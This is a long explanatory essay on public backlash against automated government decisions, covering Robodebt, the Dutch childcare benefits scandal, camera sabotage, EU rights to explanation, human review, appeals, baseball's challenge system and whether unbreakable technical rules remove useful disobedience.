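The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) describes the case of Deanna Amato, who earned A$24,811 at a café in the 2011–12 tax year. She began full-time study in February 2012 and qualified for student payments from March 21. The department later spread her earnings over the whole year, at about A$950 a fortnight, to recalculate what it should have paid her between March and June. Its first letter, in September 2017, went to an address she had left almost three years earlier. An officer left phone messages on two consecutive days in February 2018, and less than an hour after the second, an officer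 decided to apply the averaged figures. In September 2018, the department took money from her tax refund.

People carried out several of these steps, so Robodebt was never fully automated. But officers had instructions to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough if the claimant didn't explain the discrepancy. The burden of proof fell on claimants, who might need payslips from years before and might not know that the department was asking for them.

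The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Some of those affected told the court they had considered suicide, and one mother said that her son had killed himself after the government demanded repayment of a debt he did not owe.

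The protests began long before the government gave way. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which a later government set up. The department paused the system in January 2017 to improve it. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law, and it started up again. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected averaging in many cases, but these rulings didn't stop the scheme.

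The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It also found that another official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for the cabinet. The Commission cleared the other four people it investigated of corruption. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

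The scheme ended soon after the government's chief legal adviser warned in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. By then Amato and others had gone to court. The government cancelled the debts and refunded the money, and a class action brought A$112 million more in 2021, including legal costs. On June 23, 2026, the court approved another A$475 million, some of which won't reach people until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS put the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, so the new settlement averages A$3,800 per claimant.

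### The Dutch benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office pays parents a childcare benefit based on their income and the hours of care they use. Between 2004 and 2019 it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, as reported in Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). It could make parents repay everything they had ever received for a small mistake, such as leaving out a document.

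Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whom the tax office told to repay €1,500 a month, more than the wife earned. When they fell behind, penalties raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. According to the same article, courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though Dutch News' other report puts the number at just over 1,600. Neither figure shows how many of the children the courts would have removed anyway.

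The algorithm played a smaller part than in the other two cases. From 2013 the tax office used a self-learning model to pick out risky applications for its staff to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials also treated dual nationality as suspicious. But the demands for full repayment came from strict laws and the way officials and judges interpreted them. Many parents had lost their benefits before the model existed.

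The tax office stopped parents' payments without giving reasons (NL Times, 2020), so the parents couldn't easily tell what they had done wrong or that thousands of others were in the same position. A lawyer, a few journalists and two persistent members of parliament gradually worked out what had happened. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the next election and stayed in office.

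A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts. It criticised the use of data and risk scores, but most of its conclusions concern badly written laws, budget cuts and the habit of treating mistakes as fraud. It warned that the same thing could happen again because these patterns had not changed.

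The attempt to make amends also went wrong. NL Times (2026) reported in June that about 20,000 parents may have received compensation they were not entitled to, and the ministry did not explicitly deny it. Officials had assumed that their records of letters to parents were incomplete, so they decided to believe parents who said they had never received one. Ofqual's reversal was similarly generous, because it kept every inflated grade that teachers had given. A government that can no longer defend how it treated thousands of people tends to give almost everyone the benefit of the doubt, because checking each case again is slow and politically difficult.

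### A timetable, a smart district and speed cameras

In December 2017 Boston's public schools announced new start times calculated by an algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The algorithm was supposed to let teenagers sleep later, cut the cost of buses and share the unpopular times more fairly. The new schedule would have changed the hours at most of the city's schools, and some young children would have started at 7:15 a.m. Parents packed meetings and signed petitions, and the superintendent withdrew the plan about two weeks after announcing it.

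The algorithm had probably worked well. It balanced the goals school officials had given it, but many parents didn't share those goals or didn't want to change their own mornings to meet them. A human planner who proposed the same timetable might have had just as much trouble.

In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a district on Toronto's waterfront full of sensors, whose data would help manage traffic, energy and waste. Residents, academics and privacy campaigners objected to the surveillance and to a private company having so much influence over a public place. The company dropped the project in May 2020, before building it, and blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. By then, two and a half years of opposition had forced it to accept a smaller site and tighter rules on data. The critics therefore probably helped to end the project, but the pandemic makes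 it hard to say how much.

In July 2018 the French government lowered the speed limit on many two-lane country roads from 90 to 80 kilometres an hour. That November the *gilets jaunes*, or yellow vests, began nationwide protests over fuel taxes and the cost of living. People burned and smashed speed cameras, or covered them with paint or bin bags. By January 2019 the interior minister said vandals had damaged, disabled or destroyed almost 60% of the country's fixed cameras. At the end of 2019 a new law allowed local authorities to bring back the limit of 90.

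Roadside cameras are unusually easy targets. They stand alone, anyone can reach them at night, and breaking one stops its fines at once. People who object to a benefits calculation can't physically sabotage it in the same way.

### American number-plate cameras

The largest recent revolt of this kind is against cameras made by the American company Flock Safety, which record the number plates of passing vehicles. Police can search the records, including those from other towns. *Flock cameras are getting mobbed* (Brown, 2026) reported that people had cut down cameras with an electric saw in upstate New York, thrown paint at them in Oakland and rammed them with a truck in Idaho. One man in Florida sits in a lawn chair and blocks a camera's view with a piece of cardboard on a pole.

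City councils have done far more damage to Flock's camera network than the saboteurs have. Between 2021 and late August 2026, 214 cities and counties dropped Flock, 90 of them that August, according to figures from the campaign group Secure Justice in TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA, reported that San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to switch its cameras off.

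Few of these cities were reacting to a technical error. Plymouth was an exception. It cancelled its contract after the cameras wrongly flagged a motoring journalist, according to Feder's first-hand account, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (2026). A month later the company had not said when it would remove the cameras, so the police chief unplugged them. Elsewhere people have objected to the cost, to police officers misusing the records, and to how widely agencies share them. Many opponents would consider a more accurate camera worse. In Albany, California, the council rejected a replacement contract with another supplier for fewer cameras, amid worries about surveillance and immigration enforcement, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026).

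Flock says that it signs about ten new city contracts for every one it loses, and that more than 5,000 communities use its products. The 214 places that left equal about 4% of that number. The revolt is growing quickly, but most places with the cameras have kept them.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who was hit | Could they see an error? | Who had to answer for it? | Route and delay | Outcome |
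|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam grades | Students across the country, on one morning | Yes, by comparing with the teacher's grade | Education secretary and Ofqual | Street protests and pressure from MPs; 4 days | Students got the higher grade |
| Robodebt | 433,000 people over four years | Often only with old payslips | Unclear for years; two officials found corrupt in 2026 | Campaigns, tribunals and lawsuits; almost 3 years from the outcry | Debts cancelled, refunds and compensation |
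| Dutch childcare benefits | Tens of thousands of parents over 15 years | Rarely, because the tax office gave no reasons | The whole cabinet, in the end | Lawyer, press and parliament; many years | Government resigned, compensation |
| Boston school times | Families at most of the city's schools | They could see the new times before these took effect | Superintendent | Meetings and petitions; about 2 weeks | Plan withdrawn |
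| Toronto smart district | Nobody yet | Nothing had gone wrong yet | The company and a public agency | Campaigns and a lawsuit; 2½ years | Company left |
| French speed cameras | Drivers nationwide | Few fines were mistaken | Prime minister | Sabotage and mass protest; about 18 months | Local authorities could restore the old limit |
| American plate cameras | Drivers in thousands of communities | Seldom | City councils | Council votes and sabotage; varies | 214 places had left by August 2026 |

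The table suggests that a visible error helps a revolt but is not necessary. Boston's parents, Toronto's campaigners and most of Flock's opponents were not complaining about a malfunction. In the two revolts that won within weeks, in England and Boston, thousands of families got the same unwelcome news at the same time and knew which official could withdraw the decision.

### Why students won in days and claimants waited years

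Timing explains more of the difference than the number of people affected, since Robodebt also hit hundreds of thousands. Every A-level student in England received their results on the same morning, with friends, parents and teachers dealing with the same problem. Robodebt letters reached people one by one, mostly at home, and each recipient may well have thought at first that they themselves had made a mistake.

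However, the department running Robodebt greatly increased the number of letters it sent in late 2016, and an online campaign called #NotMyDebt collected hundreds of stories from recipients. The scheme was a national scandal by January 2017, but it continued, so publicity and large numbers of affected people were not enough to end it.

The British government had much less to lose by backing down than the Australian government did. Williamson could use a complete set of grades that Ofqual had already collected from teachers. This cost the Treasury little, and universities dealt with most of the consequences. The Australian government had adopted Robodebt to save money. Giving it up meant losing those savings, repaying hundreds of millions of dollars and admitting that it had broken the law.

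The students also had a deadline, because university courses would start within weeks. A promise to look into the matter by Christmas would have been useless to them. A debt dispute, by contrast, can last for years, and people who can't bear the stress may simply pay. Many of the 381,000 Australians who paid or had money taken from them never accepted that they owed anything.

Perhaps most importantly, nobody accused the students of doing anything wrong. The Australian and Dutch governments accused people of taking money they weren't entitled to, and much of the public was ready to believe it. The Dutch inquiry found that members of parliament and journalists had driven the push for tough action on fraud. The Federal Court found that many Robodebt victims felt shame at being wrongly branded "welfare cheats". People who fear their neighbours will think they are cheats are unlikely to protest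 publicly about their debts.

The Ombudsman's independent investigation should have protected claimants, but it cleared Robodebt in 2017, and ministers could then cite it against anyone who complained. The students did not face this obstacle because their case was over before any inquiry could begin.

These explanations are hard to separate. Because the students had almost every advantage and the claimants almost none, comparing them can't show which advantage mattered most. Robodebt's survival after the outcry of 2016 suggests that the cost of reversal and the suspicion of fraud mattered more than publicity. Boston fits this, since its superintendent could go back to the old timetable at little cost and nobody suspected the parents of anything. But Boston's parents were also protesting before any harm had occurred, which made their task easier.

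### Less outrage at a biased machine

People may also be less angry when a machine is to blame. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies about hiring. Participants read that a company had discriminated against women, with the decisions made by either a person or an algorithm. Those who read about an algorithm were less outraged, and also less inclined to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The difference appeared among online participants, a roughly representative sample and people who worked in technology.

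The reason seems to be motive. People assume that a manager who keeps rejecting women is prejudiced, but they are less likely to attribute prejudice to software. For the same reason, companies got less credit when an algorithm made hiring fairer than when their employees did.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments in which people rated a machine's decisions as less fair than a human's, because people can think a procedure is unfair without being furious with anyone. For example, a driver may consider an automated fine arbitrary without feeling insulted by the camera.

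If the finding holds outside the laboratory, a government that discriminates through software will face less anger than one whose officials openly do the same. The finding also gives politicians a reason to blame the software. Nine days after the exam grades were reversed, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results, but the model had done roughly what Williamson asked by keeping grades in line with earlier years. Johnson spoke too late to show whether blaming the software would have calmed the protests.

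Campaigners can counter this by identifying the people responsible for the machine's decisions. The Dutch scandal became much more damaging once it emerged that officials had treated dual nationality as suspicious, which looked like prejudice rather than a miscalculation. In Australia, the strongest findings against individuals concern what they concealed from colleagues and investigators, and have little to do with the software.

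The experiments are a limited guide to revolts. Participants read about strangers who had lost a job opportunity, whereas the students had lost their own university places. The studies also compared a person and an algorithm that did the same amount of harm. But software can repeat a mistake across a whole country in one day, so it could cause less outrage per victim and still provoke a much larger protest.

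### Was it the machine they hated?

The French case is probably the weakest evidence of resistance to machines. France had used automatic speed cameras since 2003. People had vandalised some of them before, but the mass destruction came only after the government lowered the speed limit and planned to raise fuel taxes. By then the public's opinion of the government had also changed, but the technology was almost the same.

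In London, cameras that read number plates have enforced the congestion charge since 2003 without much sabotage. In 2023, when the mayor extended a separate charge on polluting vehicles to the outer suburbs, opponents disabled or stole hundreds of cameras that did essentially the same job. The 20-year gap suggests that people did not mainly object to being charged by a machine.

Much the same is true of the Dutch scandal. Without the risk model, the tax office would still have demanded huge repayments for small mistakes, though perhaps from different families. Robodebt is harder to classify. Its basic error was to rely on averaging, which a clerk could do by hand and officials had already used on a smaller scale. Automation let officials send the results to hundreds of thousands of people without first checking each one, so the flawed policy gave many more people a grievance.

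The protests over exam grades come closest to a revolt against machine judgement itself. Students objected to a formula using the results of earlier pupils at their school to decide what they would have achieved. But the human alternative was grading by their teachers, which gave most of them better grades. If the teachers had been harsher than the algorithm, the protesters might have demanded the algorithm instead.

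These cases show less about whether people would accept rule by machine than their fame suggests. They do show that handing a decision to software does little to protect a government from backlash once people can see that they have lost something and know whom to blame.

### The revolts that never happened

Famous revolts are also a biased sample, because automated rules that people accept are rarely written about. The seven cases in the table therefore make protest look more common than it is. To measure how often automated decisions lead to protest, researchers would need a complete list of such systems, which no country has.

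In a normal year, England's exams use a statistical rule that draws little protest. Exam boards use the year group's earlier results to predict how many students nationally should get each grade, and examiners consult these predictions when they decide how many marks an A requires. The statistics resemble those Ofqual used in 2020, and they also help keep grades from rising too fast. There have been occasional rows, but nothing like the one in 2020. The main difference is that students sit the papers themselves, so each student can still do better than their school ever has. Students also have no official teacher's grade to compare with their result.

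That suggests people will tolerate a lot of statistical control as long as their own efforts still count. But in other cases, the lack of protest has a less reassuring explanation.

Australia's welfare agency had a second problem with how it calculated income, separate from Robodebt's averaging. When it was unclear exactly when someone had earned their wages, the agency spread the income over two or more benefit fortnights, even where the law did not allow this, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation*. The practice was known as income apportionment, and the law changed on December 7, 2020. Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson said in *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness* that the agency had paused about 13,000 debt reviews while it sought legal advice, and that another 87,000 files were in question.

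Income apportionment is an imperfect comparison with Robodebt because it was more a method of calculation than a fully automated system. But it involved the same agency, many of the same kinds of claimants and another unlawful way of working out their earnings, and it never became widely known. Its errors were harder to spot than Robodebt's because the method moved income between neighbouring fortnights rather than inventing earnings for months when someone had no job. Claimants did not organise against it, and the Ombudsman began looking into it only after the agencies reported the problem themselves in February 2023. Many of the people affected had probably paid without knowing there was anything to protest.

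## Do explanations, appeals and human review give people real control?

Explanations, appeals and human review give people control only if using them can change a decision or stop the system that made it. A right to appeal was little use to the Australians who didn't know the welfare agency had miscalculated their income. Other people get an explanation they can't use, or a reviewer who almost always agrees with the machine. Such remedies may still make people feel fairly treated, which has some value but also gives governments a reason to offer remedies that don't reduce their power.

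### Legal rights in Europe

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. Article 22 therefore protects people less against a government than against a bank, because a government can pass a law authorising the automated decisions it wants to make.

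The word "solely" also leaves room for evasion, since an employer could have someone click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. Courts don't always accept this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated decision, because the staff who reviewed their cases had little more than a symbolic role.

That December, the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap by ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The German credit agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. Had the court agreed, SCHUFA would have owed the borrower nothing under Article 22, even though it understood the score and the lender couldn't have explained it.

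In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court said that the customer had a right to an understandable account of how the system had actually used their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, a regulator or court must see them and weigh the two sides' interests. An explanation like this can give people some control, because a customer who learns that the refusal was caused by two bills recorded as unpaid can produce the receipts.

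Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds another right to an explanation. This right covers decisions based on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing, even when a person makes the final decision. People affected can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law entered into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the law postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until December 2, 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date seems not to have changed, but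 the postponed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. An agency could therefore tell a benefits claimant that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk yet. Article 86 also excludes safety software for managing road traffic, so it might never cover software that resets a speed limit every hour.

The Platform Work Directive should give couriers and drivers stronger rights. Under it, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. Reviewers must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country is late, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

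These rights mostly concern decisions about individuals. A driver might get a full explanation of her fine and have it cancelled, but still have no say over the speed limit.

### The Dutch court that stopped SyRI

Courts can sometimes stop a whole system. A 2014 law let the Dutch government use a system called SyRI to combine records on people's work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts, and flag those who seemed likely to be committing fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods and had no duty to tell people it had flagged them. The government kept the risk model secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt to it.

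Several civil-rights organisations and a trade union sued. On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but their main objection was that nobody outside the government could check whether SyRI picked the right people. They did not find that it had picked the wrong ones. Without access to the model, the court couldn't tell whether SyRI discriminated against poor people or immigrants. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

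Here the lack of an explanation counted against the government, not the people it was investigating. The organisations also didn't need to find a victim first, which would have been difficult because people didn't know SyRI had flagged them. But the court objected to this law's safeguards, not to risk scores as such. The Dutch parliament has since passed a broader data-sharing law, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

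### What Canada disclosed and what applicants wanted to know

Canada's immigration department has published much more about the software that sorts its visitor-visa applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The software sorts applications by complexity and can find an applicant eligible in simple cases. Only officers refuse applications, and they make the final decision on every one. The department doesn't show officers the sorting rules or the software's analysis, so that neither can influence their decisions. Outside reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept a decision tree, a fairly simple type of model, because it is easier to explain. The department's impact assessment rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

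The applicants were mostly trying to work out what the officers wanted. One described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stay and received a letter refusing the visa because of insufficient finances. Others compared waiting times, because the official estimate had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused visas asked whether to apply again before the birth or wait until the next year.

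The official documents would not have helped any of them. The impact assessment has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which need a long answer, and many of the records it mentions are not public. An auditor can learn from it that the department tests for bias, but it doesn't include how much money a traveller needs to have. Such disclosures partly meet Lazar's demand for publicity, but they give an applicant almost nothing to use in challenging a refusal.

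The study doesn't show that the software caused these problems. The vague refusals came from officers, and applicants rarely mentioned an algorithm. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts, but only about 5% (roughly 160) fell into the groups specifically about visitor visas. People who post on Reddit may also be unusually confused or unhappy.

The more serious gap is that the safeguards don't cover delays. Software that speeds up simple applications gives little help to people with complex ones, who may still wait more than a year. The promise that a human makes every refusal doesn't help people who haven't been refused, and an officer who doesn't know the sorting rules can't explain the delay.

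### What human reviewers do

Canada hides the software's analysis from officials because they may simply follow a machine's recommendation. From 2014, software at Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. The low rate doesn't prove that clerks were deferring to the software, because they would also have left correct categories alone. But the categories came from a short questionnaire, which seems unlikely to have been right 99% of the time.

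Experiments suggest that the main problem may not be that advice comes from a machine. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In an experiment with 904 other people, participants followed advice more often when it fitted a stereotype about the group of the person it concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants didn't do this, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them wary of discrimination.

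Some judges in Kentucky seem to have followed a risk score selectively. The law required them to release defendants with low or moderate scores without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. The economist Alex Albright found that they overrode this default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Letting people overrule software can therefore bring back prejudices that the software was supposed to remove.

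Reviewers can catch errors when they have information of their own. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave wrong risk scores to some reports of child abuse and neglect. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that call screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. The screeners had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. A clerk who sees only a score and has three minutes for each file would struggle to catch such errors.

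The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't oversee the algorithms as intended. Green also warned that requiring oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable, much like the "human-washing" in the robot-judge experiments. An agency could test its reviewers by slipping files with known errors into their work and counting how many they correct.

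### Why so few people appeal

An appeal can give the person affected more control than a routine review, because they choose when to use it and often know facts that the file leaves out. Most people don't appeal, though, even when they would have a good chance of winning. In 2023, private Medicare plans, which insure older and disabled Americans, refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of these refusals, but the insurers at least partly reversed more than 80% of the ones they reconsidered, according to the health research group KFF. Some of these insurers use software to help decide, but the figures include refusals by staff too.

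People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody appealed were probably correct more often. Even if only a quarter of them were wrong, about 700,000 mistakes would have gone unchallenged. An appeal takes time and paperwork, and people who are ill or short of money often have the least energy for it.

Winning an appeal also usually settles only one case, as the tribunal rulings against Robodebt did.

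### Two challenges a team

Major League Baseball (MLB) introduced an appeal in 2026 that is free and takes seconds. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, an umpire decides whether it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary rectangle above home plate. The pitch is called a strike if it did and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

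Major League Baseball now reverses the usual arrangement by using a machine to review a person's decisions. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the umpire's ball or strike call by tapping his head immediately afterwards. Twelve cameras track every pitch, and a scoreboard graphic shows whether the ball touched the strike zone. A challenge takes about 15 seconds, according to MLB (2025). Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right.

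Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, and 54% succeeded, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). That is about 2.3 corrected calls a game. Umpires call around 150 pitches a game and get roughly 94% right, so challenges probably correct only about a quarter of their mistakes.

Some players are also much better at appealing than others. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Over the season, challenges gained Cincinnati about 17 runs and lost Cleveland about 13. In the playoffs, teams challenged more often and batters won more of their challenges, according to the Associated Press's *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026). If an equal right to a 15-second appeal helps some professionals this much more than others, a complicated benefits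 appeal will probably favour people with education or a lawyer even more.

In an earlier poll by The Athletic, 63.4% of 134 players opposed letting machines call balls and strikes, according to Bleacher Report's *MLB Pitcher Says Potential ABS Robot-Umpire Rule Change Would 'Ruin Baseball'*. Players were more open to a limited version that let them challenge a human umpire's calls. MLB tried both full automation and challenges in the minor leagues, then polled players and field staff at the highest minor-league level. Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025) reported that 54% preferred challenges, 38% preferred human umpires alone and only 8% wanted the machine to make every call.

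By July 2026, most players at the All-Star Game spoke well of the system, according to KTOP-AM's *MLB stars praise ABS for more than just accuracy* (2026). Fans at the ballpark enjoy it too, and players told ESPN that crowds get loud when the result appears (*What MLB players think of automated ball-strike challenge rule*, 2026). The wider public is less interested. Scripps News' *Survey* reported that 38% of Americans surveyed loved the change, 20% didn't, and 42% had no opinion.

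Jared Young of the New York Mets told ESPN that a player who doesn't challenge a bad call has only himself to blame, "so I feel like there's no more complaining." Less complaining would be welcome in a sport where disputed calls have led to many ejections. The same reasoning would be more troubling in a benefits office, because if claimants can appeal, officials can blame them for every error they fail to challenge, including errors they had no way of noticing.

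The challenge system gives players real control, because a successful challenge changes the call at once. But they can challenge only how the umpire applies the rule, not the zone itself, which runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, or the rule that a ball touching any part of it is a strike. The catcher Reese McGuire told ESPN that perhaps more of the ball should have to be inside the zone.

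Players influenced those rules mainly before the system reached the major leagues. During testing, MLB lowered the automated zone after players reported that it was taller than they expected, and their preference for challenges was a key reason MLB rejected full automation. The four players on the committee that approved the system voted three to one in favour, reflecting votes at all 30 clubs, according to Newsday. But six of the committee's 11 members were team owners, so they could have outvoted everyone else. Even so, the players had a union to speak for them and several years of trials, which welfare claimants seldom have.

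### Accepting a decision that went the other way

Some tools aim to make people accept a decision without giving them a way to change it. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the losing side's willingness to treat the result as legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could strengthen it. Their 181 American participants voted on three proposals, including one to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Each time, they learned that the decision had gone against them.

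About half of the participants had earlier spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a chart that arranged other people by how strongly an AI predicted they would support the proposal, based on those people's interviews. This group opened at least three profiles with different views, and could hear those people describe their experiences in their own voices.

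Among people who had not given an interview, the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, though that could be due to chance. Support for the policies barely changed, so the chart seems to have made people more accepting of losing without changing their minds.

The interview made people feel more heard, but it also weakened the chart's effect. Among people who were interviewed, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse when they lost. If so, giving people a chance to speak may make them harder to satisfy when what they say doesn't change the outcome.

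The votes didn't actually count, because the researchers had arranged for every participant to lose every time. They also chose which profiles to show so that the average opinion matched the announced result. This was a sensible way to study losers, but it meant that people came to trust a process that was fixed against them. Some participants suspected, broadly correctly, that the percentages weren't real. One then heard their own recording and concluded that the profiles, at least, were genuine, which was also broadly correct.

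A tool like this earns consent when it gives losers a true reason to accept the result, such as evidence that most people voted the other way and had thought about it. If people would be just as satisfied with a rigged count, the tool is manufacturing consent. To test this, researchers could run honest and rigged votes side by side and publish anonymous ballots so that participants could find their own and check the total. If the tool raised trust only when the count was honest, it would be helping people judge the process.

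The choice of stories can influence people even when the count is accurate. A government that wanted to raise a tax could show opponents the three most sympathetic people who would benefit, without saying anything false. Picking the stories at random would make this harder.

Losers also have more reason to accept a decision if they can try to reverse it later. Several participants wanted a chance to vote again or revise the proposals. One said they would honour a result they disliked, but added, "Can I protest it? Can I write letters? Yes."

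## What happens when a machine's rule cannot be broken?

When software makes a rule impossible to break, people can no longer refuse to obey it, and such refusal is one of the ways lawmakers learn that a rule is bad. People who dislike the rule can still get it changed if they control the software or can withhold something the government needs. AI could weaken that leverage too, if it takes over the work that governments now depend on people to do.

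### What people ought to do and what they can do

A legal rule sets out what people ought to do, whereas a hard technical constraint determines only what they can do, as the British legal scholar Roger Brownsword explained in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019). His example is London's Gatwick airport, which closed for two days in December 2018 after someone saw a drone nearby. The government promised the police new powers and widened the no-fly zone around airports to three miles. Other people wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone near an airport, an approach Brownsword calls technological management.

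A drone owner can decide whether to obey a no-fly zone. If her drone's motors cut out at the boundary, she no longer has that choice, just as a driver has no choice about speeding in a car that can't exceed the limit.

Around 2000, in an essay republished as *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had made the broader argument that software regulates people much as law does. This view became famous as "code is law". A website for adults, for instance, could check only that a visitor is over 18, or it could require a digital card that also reveals her name and address. Visitors have to accept whichever design the programmers chose. Lessig concluded that the public should have a role in choosing the code, since people write it, and that keeping the government out only leaves the choice to private interests.

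A constraint can also be harder to challenge than a rule. Suppose an online benefits form can't be submitted without a home address. A homeless man can't make a claim, so the agency never refuses him and he has no decision to appeal. A clerk applying the same rule would have to refuse his claim, and he could appeal that refusal.

Constraints can protect people too. Brownsword notes that internet users agree to the use of their data without reading what they are agreeing to. Software that kept the data private by default might protect them better than a right to refuse that they rarely use.

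### Why some disobedience is useful

In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was a hanging offence. Juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings, sometimes against plain evidence, to save the thief's life. If software had valued the goods correctly, more people would have been hanged. Juries' resistance to harsh laws also gave the people those laws were meant to protect a reason to want them changed. In 1830 bankers petitioned Parliament to end the death penalty for forgery because it made juries reluctant to convict.

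Ordinary lawbreakers can expose a bad rule as well. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967. Men who broke the law and lived otherwise unremarkable lives were evidence that it served no good purpose. If the state could have prevented every offence, reformers would have had much less evidence.

Civil disobedience means breaking a rule openly, usually while accepting the penalty, in order to change it. In February 1960 four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed after the staff refused to serve them. Similar sit-ins spread across the South, and the Greensboro counter began serving Black customers that July. The tactic worked because the students could break the rule, and somebody then had to respond in public. If the store's door had unlocked only for white customers, the students could still have picketed outside, but nobody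 would have had to decide whether to serve them or remove them.

The argument shows that a society benefits from some room to break its rules, but not how much. It also doesn't make disobedience good in general, since most tax evaders, for example, aren't exposing an unjust tax.

### Is it fairer if nobody can break the rule?

The best reply is that people don't all get the same leeway to break a rule. The jurors who undervalued stolen goods could be merciful to a defendant they liked and strict with a stranger. Kentucky's judges had the same kind of discretion, and they overrode a risk score's default more often for Black defendants. The American Civil Liberties Union reported in 2020 that Black Americans were more than three times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although the two groups used it at similar rates. A constraint that applied to everyone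 would at least not depend on whom the police chose to search.

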